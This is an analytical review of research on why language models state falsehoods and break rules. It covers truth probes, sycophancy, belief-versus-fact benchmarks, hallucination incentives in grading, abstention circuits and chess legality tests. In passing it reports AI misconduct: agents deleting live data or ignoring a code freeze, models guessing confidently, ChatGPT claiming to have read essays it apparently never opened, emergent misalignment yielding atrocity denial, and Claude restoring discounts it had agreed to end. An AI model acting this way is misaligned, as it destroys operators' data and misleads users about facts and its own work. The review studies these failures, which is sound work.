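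Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B to play historical figures, among them Darwin, who believed things now known to be false. They measured the effect with a probe, on a scale where the model's typical false statement sits at 0 and its typical true statement at 1. Training the model to stay in character moved the readings for beliefs of the figure's era by only 0.05, even though the model asserted those beliefs. Readings shifted much more in models trained into emergent misalignment, a broad turn towards harmful behaviour. Denials of historical atrocities and similar claims moved by 0.28, and the model defended its claims under challenge 56% of the time.

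Role-play isn't bullshit, since the user asked for it, but sycophancy is closer. The user has asked a real question, and a doctorate in somebody's biography is enough to change the answer the model gives when left alone. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes an index that is high when a model's claims vary independently of its beliefs. The index is low for a model that always states what it believes and for one that always states the opposite, which fits Frankfurt's point about liars. By that standard, a sycophantic model is indifferent to truth on only some questions, so calling it "indifferent to truth" without qualification is too broad.

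In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) coined the term "careless speech" for output that is plausible, helpful and confident but contains inaccuracies, misleading references or bias. They worry less about obvious hallucinations than about small errors that experts also miss, because these could accumulate over years and erode science, education and a society's shared knowledge of facts. They want the law to require providers to minimize careless speech, and they draw on a German case in which a court held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

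The proposal rests on their claim that language models are "incidental truth tellers", whose true answers are an accident of probability and human feedback. This is right if "accident" means that nothing guarantees truth, as the sycophancy results illustrate. It is wrong if it means that nothing in training favours truth, since their own article describes how feedback and authoritative sources can do so.

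Wachter and colleagues also write that models have no internal conception of expertise or confidence, but the probe evidence counts against this. A signal that separates what a model knows from what it doesn't, before it writes the first word of its answer, looks much like a measure of confidence. A model may have this signal and guess anyway, since much of its training rewards guessing. Wachter and colleagues could fairly reply that a speaker who can tell it doesn't know the answer and gives one regardless is still careless, perhaps more so than one who can't tell.

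### What the user believes

When an engineer types "I believe this is the test database", the message is evidence of what the engineer believes, and perhaps of which database it is. An agent that confuses the two may treat a mistaken belief as fact and act on it.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks that tests whether models distinguish belief, knowledge and fact. In the task that attracted the most attention, a user writes "I believe that", followed by a claim, and then asks "Do I believe that" same claim. The right answer is always yes, even if the claim is false. Fifteen models averaged 54.4% accuracy when the claim was false.

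The later journal version covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models from GPT-4o onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user held the belief. When someone else held it ("Mary believes that"), they were only 1.6% less likely. One of the researchers, James Zou, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If a user tells ChatGPT that they believe people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe people use, it explains that the 10% figure is a myth. Zou concludes that models lack a complete or consistent picture of the person they are talking to. The Nature Asia release notes that a mental health doctor, for instance, often has to acknowledge a patient's false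 belief to treat them.

The problem nearly disappears with Mary, which is odd if the models can't represent beliefs, and in August 2026 there was a better explanation. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested ten open models on the same 1,000 claims, replacing "believe" with 18 different expressions. Accuracy was 28 points higher on true claims than on false ones with "believe" and 50 points higher with "vaguely remember", but 14 points lower with "seriously doubt". When users said they were anywhere from 0% to 80% confident, the five largest models did well on both true and false claims, but at 100% their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points.

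Nguyen and Salim think that when the models are asked whether the user believes something, they check whether it is true instead. Models got 25.1% of the questions about false claims right when their written reasoning did this, and 75.8% when it didn't. Adding an instruction not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions, and an instruction to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%. One sentence in the prompt could hardly have given the models an ability they lacked. However, about a fifth of the answers were still wrong with the instruction not to fact-check, and Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed models or conversations longer than one turn.

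This failure is also hard to reconcile with the claim that models are indifferent to truth. If they were, we would not expect the truth of a belief to affect their answers to questions about what somebody believes. Since models give truth too little weight when they are sycophantic and too much here, the problem seems to be deciding when truth matters. The habit of checking facts is even useful to the engineer with the database, as long as the agent has some way to check them.

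### What is left of the claim

Language models have some representation of truth, at least for settled facts in the models whose internals researchers have been able to examine. The accident argument needs only the weaker claim that this representation is limited and unreliable. The information varies with the layer, the wording and the difficulty of the statement. It often adds little to what the output already shows, and a confident user can override it.

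It also doesn't cover the facts that matter in many accidents. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that correctness is a relation between a model's output and the world, and that the model need not represent this relation at all. Suppose someone fits a flawless truth probe to an agent that is about to delete rows from the production database, and reads the probe at the words "this is the test database". If everything in the agent's input suggests a test copy, the probe will classify the statement as true even though it is false.

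It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the strongest systems, because most of the experiments used open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and outsiders can't fit probes to closed models. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, the probe's score fell from 0.95 for the smallest of the three models to 0.89 for the largest, so a larger model's knowledge may be harder to read, even though it will know more facts.

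## Why models state falsehoods with confidence

In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. The correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of the three abstained, which here means declining to answer or replying "I don't know".

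Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) open *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* with this example. The paper appeared in *Nature*, and three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. The researchers define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. They argue that the first stage of training would produce some of these even if every sentence in the training text were true, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. If they are right, this explains why a model often answers even when its activations indicate that it doesn't know.

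### From writing statements to judging them

A model that wrote only valid statements could also be used to tell valid statements from invalid ones, because it would give the valid ones a higher probability. So where validity is hard to judge, a model that imitates its training text will write some invalid statements. Kalai and colleagues formalize this intuition as an inequality.

Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of errors, containing |V| and |E| texts respectively. Together they make up a finite set of plausible texts, which excludes gibberish. Let p be the probability distribution of the training text, which is assumed to contain no errors, and let q be the model's learned distribution. The model's error rate, err, is q(E), the probability that it generates an error.

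Now set the model a sorting task. Half the items are texts drawn from p, all valid, and half are errors picked from E with equal chances. The model's own probabilities do the sorting: a text x counts as "valid" if q(x) > 1/|E| and as "error" otherwise. Call the share of items it sorts wrongly err_iiv, for "is it valid". Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Let T be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ = |q(T) − p(T)|, the difference between how often the model's output falls in T and how often training text does. If both corrections are small, a model that misclassifies a tenth of the items will generate errors at least about a fifth of the time.

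The factor of two comes from comparing the two tasks. An error that the model wrongly sorts as valid has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's output but only 1/(2|E|) in the sorting task, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The model can also sort valid texts wrongly by giving them too little probability. If δ is small, the model's output falls in this low-probability region about as often as training text does. There are too few valid texts to account for much of that output, so most of it is false.

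Training tends to make δ small. If the model's output fell in T too often or too rarely, multiplying the probability of every text in T by a suitable factor would lower the training penalty, so a model at a minimum of that penalty has no such gap. This is a weak form of calibration, the property of a weather forecaster whose stated chances of rain match how often it rains. A program that always printed "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text terribly and its δ would be large. The bound therefore applies to models trained only to predict the next word. Later training can break calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reprints OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning.

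### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn to sort well-spelled sentences from misspelled ones because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow any. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is in the autumn, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three wrong dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all of them true, and 20% concern someone whose birthday appears only once. The model could memorise all of these one-off facts, but their share indicates how many other facts are missing. Alan Turing found that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of being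 a new species. By the same reasoning, about 20% of further birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text.

Nothing in training can favour the right date for those people. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* exploits this by treating each missing birthday as if someone chose it at random after training had ended. A guess among 365 dates is wrong 364 times out of 365, so the expected error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%. The exact theorem, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

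err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the share of one-off statements, |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (here 364), and N is the number of training statements. With the figures above, this gives 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%, less δ. With only a million statements the third term grows to 12 percentage points and the guarantee falls below 8%, so the theorem says little about small collections of facts.

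Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove these errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated learner that memorises every birthday it has seen. For anyone else's birthday, it answers "I don't know" exactly as often as that answer appears for that question in the training text, and otherwise picks a date at random. Learning how often people abstain doesn't help it decide when to abstain itself, and its error rate is still close to 20%.

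The setting is artificial because it assumes that each fact has one wording and that training questions resemble users' questions. But it explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats capitals many times. Kalai and colleagues also report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

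Some theorists go further and argue that no model could ever stop hallucinating. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) takes any list of computable models and defines a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second, and so on. It also cites the halting problem, which is that no program can decide in every case whether a given program will ever stop. These proofs show that no model can answer everything correctly, but they either count abstention as a failure or don't allow it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the Kalai paper, concludes instead that hallucination is avoidable because models can abstain. OpenAI's definition, which doesn't count abstention as hallucination, is more useful for assessing accident risk, since a model that declines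 to name a drug dose has not misled anyone about it.

### Why guessing wins

The training that follows next-word prediction has reduced hallucination a good deal. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remainder largely to grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model assigns its best answer a 5% chance of being right, answering earns an expected 0.05 points and abstaining earns zero. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining at any confidence above zero, as it does for a student in an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

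"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply, such as "I don't know", may score 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations may score 5 or 6. Developers choose training data and methods partly by such scores, so they favor models that guess.

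On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's older model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and hardly ever abstained. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. GPT-5-mini trailed because it abstained. When the prompt asked for a best guess every time, its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

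The remedy is to charge for mistakes. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose t/(1−t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is c, it can expect

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

points for answering. This is above zero when c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t. Adding ct to both sides leaves c > t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

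For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints it as 2.) A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should abstain. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Under ordinary grading, the model that is 60% sure could expect 0.6 points for answering.

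The same calculation applies to actions. Suppose an agent is 97% sure that a database is a test copy. It should delete records without checking only if wiping the live data would be less than about 32 times as bad as finishing the job would be good (0.97/0.03 = 32.3). PocketOS lost three months of customer data, which surely exceeds that threshold, and an agent can often check with a single command. But common tests of agents don't penalize mistakes either. SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, gives zero to both a wrong repair and a reply that admits uncertainty.

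### Telling models what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the scoring rule, so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes. In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. They used confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. In the prompt, they described each penalty as an equivalent reward for abstaining, such as 75% credit for "I don't know".

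They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the average score per question when a wrong answer loses one point.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
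| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and with one exception the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. But they were too confident to abstain often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored higher.

Ordinary grading would also have discouraged developers from adopting the safeguard. When no rule was stated, the safeguard reduced false answers from all four models but also lowered their accuracy, in Grok 4's case from 49% to 36%. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model would have to infer that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than inventing a lift's load limit.

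### Inside the decision to answer

Kalai and colleagues treat the model as a black box. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information.

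Nguyen and colleagues compared the scores a model gives to possible first tokens of its reply. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin a phrase such as "Insufficient evidence". The sign of this margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain 97.6% of the time. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, which means the scores partly reflected whether a question could be answered. Yet the margin was still positive, favouring an answer, for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions.

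The researchers looked for the parts responsible by attaching an adjustable dial to each component of the model and tuning the dials so that it answered only the answerable questions. They then repeated the tuning twice, once while pushing all the dials towards "on" and once while pushing them towards "off". The components whose dials did not move with the push, typically about 5% of the total, make up what they call the commit-abstain circuit. Components that favour answering tend to sit in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the preference for answering that has already built up.

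Strengthening the abstaining components two- or threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but refusals of answerable ones rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even a thousandfold increase didn't eliminate the unsupported answers. Removing the components that favour answering made the models answer more often, so the two groups of components don't simply oppose each other. The ones that favour answering seem to carry much of the information about which questions are answerable.

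A small classifier that read the circuit's activations was right about whether to answer 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margin, and it cut needless refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar classifier that read randomly chosen components brought almost no improvement. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that this kind of hallucination occurs because the model uses the relevant signal poorly, not because it lacks the signal.

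This result fits the theory that training rewards guessing, though the experiment doesn't show that grading created the circuit. It also covers only questions that have no answer, or none in the material supplied, so it leaves out wrong answers to questions that have a correct answer, such as when a stranger's birthday is.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The version in use since October 2026 has 3,000 private questions, which models answer in their own words and without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* defines the "hallucination rate" as

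incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The rate is the share of false answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so a model that got 99 questions right and guessed wrongly on the hundredth would have a rate of 100%. On an earlier version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It is a tiny model that nearly always declined to answer when it didn't have the right answer.

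The rates vary widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published on 28 October, gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, gives 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both newer OpenAI models.

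Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave false answers to 11% of the other 42%, so a user would see false answers to 4.6% of all questions. Argon answered 48% correctly and gave false answers to about 2% of all questions. Artificial Analysis doesn't give Opus 5.5's accuracy in that article, but it does give a combined score of 48. For both Gemini models, the combined score is very close to the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If the same holds for Opus, it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. On that estimate, Opus answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but about one in five of the answers it gave was false, compared with one in fourteen for Carbon.

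Kalai and colleagues argued that separate hallucination tests wouldn't change much while the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing. At least one main leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index, now gives some credit for avoiding hallucinations. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the firm attributed that model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations. The version of the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and a low hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and has so far abstained on the rest. If it then guesses once, a right answer adds 10 units to its score and a wrong one subtracts 5/0.4, or 12.5. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only when its confidence is above 12.5/22.5, or about 56%, whereas a test of accuracy alone would reward guessing at any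 confidence. But HLE-Diamond, another test in the index with a weight of 10%, still counts only right answers.

### Bad incentives or a missing world model

Marcus instead thinks models hallucinate because they lack world models. The two explanations lead to the same predictions in many cases, so the useful evidence comes from cases where their predictions differ.

Errors about birthdays that never appear in the training text favour the statistical account. The theorem covers any system that has learned to match the distribution of that text, whatever its internal workings, so even an excellent world model wouldn't supply a date that no document contained. A person who understands the world doesn't know a stranger's birthday either but, unlike the model, admits it.

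The effect of stated penalties also suggests that confident falsehoods have causes other than a poor world model. One added instruction raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, and an instruction can't supply a world model that Grok lacked. Differences in guessing between models of similar ability are also hard to attribute to world models. In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied on the general index, but Argon's guessing rate was 4% and Astra's was 50%. Astra moved ahead on the October version of the index. Argon's lower guessing rate probably doesn't come from a far better world model.

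Marcus's account better explains errors that models make despite having all the information they need. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. Kalai and colleagues attribute this error to "poor models", meaning models that represent a problem badly. The word reaches the model as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Invented references are harder for the statistical theory to explain. Books and articles are mentioned in many places, so facts that appear only once should be rare among them, yet models have often made up titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. This supports part of Marcus's point, though storing titles poorly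 is a narrower defect than having no world model.

The cause is harder to identify when a model makes false claims about its current session. ChatGPT discussed essays by Amanda Guinzburg that it had probably never opened. It may have been bluffing, or it may have had no usable record of what it had opened. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by telling the model that false claims about what it has read carry a heavy penalty. If the claims stopped, the model had the information and the incentive was the cause. If they continued at the same rate, the record was probably missing or unused.

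For stored facts, then, the evidence favours Kalai and colleagues. Accidents with agents more often depend on facts about the current situation, where the scoring rule is weaker because it compares the threshold with the model's own confidence. If the penalty for a mistake is high enough, an agent that is 60% sure it has the test database will stop and check. But an agent that is 99.9% sure, because everything in its input suggests a test copy, will go ahead unless the penalty is 999 times the reward for success.

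## Stating a rule and keeping to it

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus describes asking ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight in chess. ChatGPT correctly answered that it can't, because only knights can jump and a queen has to stop when a piece blocks its path. But a reader had sent Marcus a game in which ChatGPT moved a queen over a knight.

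The accident argument's second premise is that language models lack a reliable grasp of the rules people give them, and Marcus offers this kind of evidence for it. However, the rule for how a queen moves is constitutive, meaning that it helps to define chess, and someone who moves a queen through a knight is no longer playing chess. An operating rule limits what a system may do in an activity that could continue without the limit. One example is "Change nothing during the code freeze," where a code freeze is a period in which nobody may alter a program.

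A chess server rejects illegal moves and Lean rejects invalid proof steps, but a database will carry out a deletion even during a code freeze. Models can also learn the rules of chess from countless web pages, and those rules are the same everywhere, whereas an operating rule may appear only in one sentence of one company's instructions. Breaking an operating rule would often let an agent finish its task, while an illegal move never wins a chess game.

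Keeping to a rule of either kind takes more than knowing it. A chess player also has to know where the pieces are, notice that the rule forbids the move she has in mind, and choose another. ChatGPT's explanation shows only that it could state the rule. Its queen move could have come from a failure at any of the other steps.

### The argument from world models

Marcus thinks ChatGPT didn't know where the pieces were. He defines a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" and ideally up-to-date internal representation of some set of entities in some part of the world. A wandering ant has one, because it keeps track of its position and can walk straight home. So does a company whose database holds an address for each customer. Alan Turing's chess program of 1949 kept a record of the board and updated it after every move, and conventional chess software still works this way.

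Nobody can point to a component like that in a language model. Marcus argues that the models play chess openings decently because their training text contains so many of them, but get lost and make illegal moves by the middle of the game, when there are billions of possible positions and little left to imitate. He believes they lack proper world models of everything else too. A system with no model of its subject, or of the conversation it is in, can't reliably tell when an instruction applies, so Marcus concludes that trusting it with our lives puts them at risk.

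One weakness in Marcus's argument is that it infers a missing ability from a missing component. A neural network could keep track of a board in a form that no programmer would recognise, and Marcus admits one solid case, a small Othello model in which researchers found a record of the board and altered it. He has less support for extending the argument from chess to safety. In his main example of a broken instruction, the user was trying to get round it, and a model that breaks a rule under deliberate pressure may still follow it well enough in ordinary use.

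Project Vend, which he also cites, supports his argument better. Anthropic let Claude run a small shop, and an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Nobody had attacked the system, and Claude had made the rule itself. It is hard to say whether Claude lost track of the decision or gave in to the next customer who asked, and only the first would be a case of a missing world model.

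### Illegal moves in strange positions

If models rely on having similar games to imitate, they should make more illegal moves as positions become less familiar. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested this in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, using 500 positions of each of three types. The familiar positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the near-familiar positions, a program played ten random legal moves for each side from the normal start, and the researchers discarded any result already in the database. For the unfamiliar positions, the program placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random, keeping only legal arrangements.

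Each model received the position as a line of text in standard notation, which lists the pieces row by row, and had to recommend one move. The table gives the share of recommended moves that were illegal.

| Model | Familiar | Near-familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
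| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

(The models wrote every move in two notations. The GPT figures come from one and the Gemini and Claude figures from the other, a choice that shifts the GPT models' overall rates by four to six percentage points.)

The rules are the same in all 1,500 positions, and checking whether a move is legal is a short mechanical procedure. Pleiss and colleagues argue that anyone who had really learned the rules would slow down in a strange position but wouldn't break the rules more often. They cite an experiment in which unfamiliar symbols for the pieces slowed both expert and novice human players, while error rates stayed below 1%. They didn't test human players on the 1,500 positions, so the comparison is indirect.

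They are less convincing on reasoning, which they suspect is mainly a better way to retrieve what the model has memorised. GPT-5 wrote about 17,000 tokens on an average unfamiliar position, five times as many as on a familiar one, and its illegal moves fell from 65.0% to 12.4%. Almost certainly nobody had seen those positions before, so it can't have retrieved the answers, and a good deal of its reasoning must have been applying the rules.

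GPT-5's remaining failures, at 12.4%, are also mostly confined to positions where it is in check. Random placement leaves the side to move in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones, and a player in check must make a move that ends the threat to the king. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 moved illegally in 21.9% of the unfamiliar positions where it was in check and in only 0.9% of the others. The weaker models did worse in unfamiliar positions even without a check. In those cases, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in near-familiar positions to 51.7% in unfamiliar ones.

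Check in chess works rather like a code freeze. An ordinary move that would have been legal a turn earlier may now be illegal because of something elsewhere on the board, and a player who looks only at the piece and its path won't notice.

### Misreading the board

Some illegal moves may come from misreading the position rather than from failing to follow the rules. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models from late 2025 to score 500 positions without pawns, then the same positions rotated 180 degrees. Rotating such a board makes practically no difference to who is winning. Yet even the most consistent model scored the two versions within three pawns' worth of each other in only 10.6% of pairs.

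The models often refused to score the turned boards. The six models were given 3,000 of these boards in total, and in 1,324 cases they called the position illegal or impossible. In 818 of those cases, they gave as their reason that one side had more than one king. Every board had exactly one king of each colour, so the models were applying a correct rule to pieces that weren't there.

Hu and colleagues also tested the models on 500 illegal positions, such as ones with two white kings or a white pawn on the first row. The prompt told the models to check each position and return a blank instead of a score if it was illegal. DeepSeek Chat did so for 44.2% of the illegal positions, Grok 4.1 Fast for 55.6%, GPT-5.1 for 90.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 96.0%. Gemini was the only one of the six models that reasoned before answering, which may account for its lead. But a high rejection rate doesn't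 prove that a model has a firm grasp of the rules, because models readily reject legal positions too.

### Streets, planets and Othello

A model can also obey every rule that anyone checks while having a poor understanding of what the rules are based on. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on New York taxi routes. The models nearly always proposed turns that a driver could legally take, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map those turns implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them passing over others. The directions also became much less reliable when the researchers forced detours. Communications of the ACM's *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn’t Have a Coherent Understanding* concluded that even the best language models form no true model of the world and its rules, but the taxi experiment alone can't support a claim that broad.

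The group's next experiment copied a famous episode in the history of science. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits, but he couldn't explain why the ellipses worked. Isaac Newton could, with a law for the force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r².

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. In one, the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. A simple method given the true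 masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues tried a smaller version of the experiment on three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions over time, with the force given at ten points, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. The prompt didn't reveal that the numbers were forces, so this tests whether a model recognises that Newton's law applies. All three could surely have stated the law if asked, much as ChatGPT could explain how the queen moves in chess.

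In a February 2026 reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the failure to the training set-up. Vafa's model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing at the start of training to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from its own small errors.

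They then varied how many past positions the model received as input. With only the two latest positions, a simple linear read-out recovered the gravitational force from the model's activations almost exactly (R² = 0.999). With 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the R² for the dimensions of the ellipse was 0.998. So the model with the longer input had learned Kepler's description instead of Newton's, and it predicted the orbits more accurately.

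This shows that the ordinary architecture of language models can arrive at a physical law, but not that language models in use have done so. Every sun in the Liu data has the same mass, which makes the force far easier to work out, and a language model that could see only two tokens would be useless. The experiments consistently show that accurate predictions don't reveal which law, if any, a model has learned. This matters for accidents because the difference shows up only when someone gives the model a new kind of task.

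The Othello results fit this too. Vafa and colleagues trained their own models on 20 million Othello games, and nearly all the moves the models proposed were legal. When they then trained one to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board, but one with the same legal moves as the real board. It had kept as much of the position as it needed to choose the next move. This partial record was still useful for other purposes. A model trained on games learned to judge which colour held more squares with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for the same network without that training.

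Marcus is therefore wrong if he means that language models form nothing like a world model, but he is right that what they form may be incomplete in ways users can't see. An agent might likewise keep track of what its task requires and lose track of everything else. For example, an agent repairing a program has to know which files it has changed, but it can finish the repair without ever using the fact that a code freeze is in force.

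### Chess at the end of 2026

Marcus wrote about ChatGPT and o3 as they were in mid-2025, and results from around that time support him. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models and found that only the strongest reasoning models consistently beat an opponent that moved at random, even when they could ask for a list of legal moves. In *ChessArena* (2026), none of 13 models beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur.

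Those findings are out of date. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a running table, estimates playing strength on the rating scale of the chess website Lichess. In mid-November 2026 it rated Maia-1100 at 1628 and a player that moves at random at 400. Below are some of the language models, with the share of their moves that were legal on the first attempt.

| Model and reasoning setting | Rating | Legal at first attempt | Games |
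|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 99.8% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 99.5% | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 98.2% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 1783 | 98.7% | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 99.6% | 118 |
| GPT-5, medium | 1085 | 100.0% | 22 |

Some of these ratings rest on very few games. Gemini's true rating could plausibly be anywhere from about 2040 to 2450. Even so, the best models now play better than most amateurs, and repeating openings doesn't explain their skill. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests models on new positions from games that begin with six random moves by each side. In December 2025, every leading model found the best move in fewer than 40% of them. By July 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 64%. Epoch AI also tested five experienced human players on a slightly harder sample.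 Two scored 75%, and the other three scored between 40% and 50%.

The last two rows of the table, however, suggest that a model can play legally in ordinary games and still make illegal moves on unusual boards. GPT-5 made no illegal first attempts in 22 games, but 12.4% of its moves were illegal when the pieces were scattered randomly, probably at the same reasoning setting. Ordinary games seldom produce such boards, so the near-perfect figures for Gemini 4 and GPT-6 don't show how those models would do on them. Finding out would require repeating the test by Pleiss and colleagues. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist whom Marcus quotes, forced illegal moves from o3 after four moves in one game and six in another, although o3 has a legality rate of 99.2% in the Lichess-scale table.

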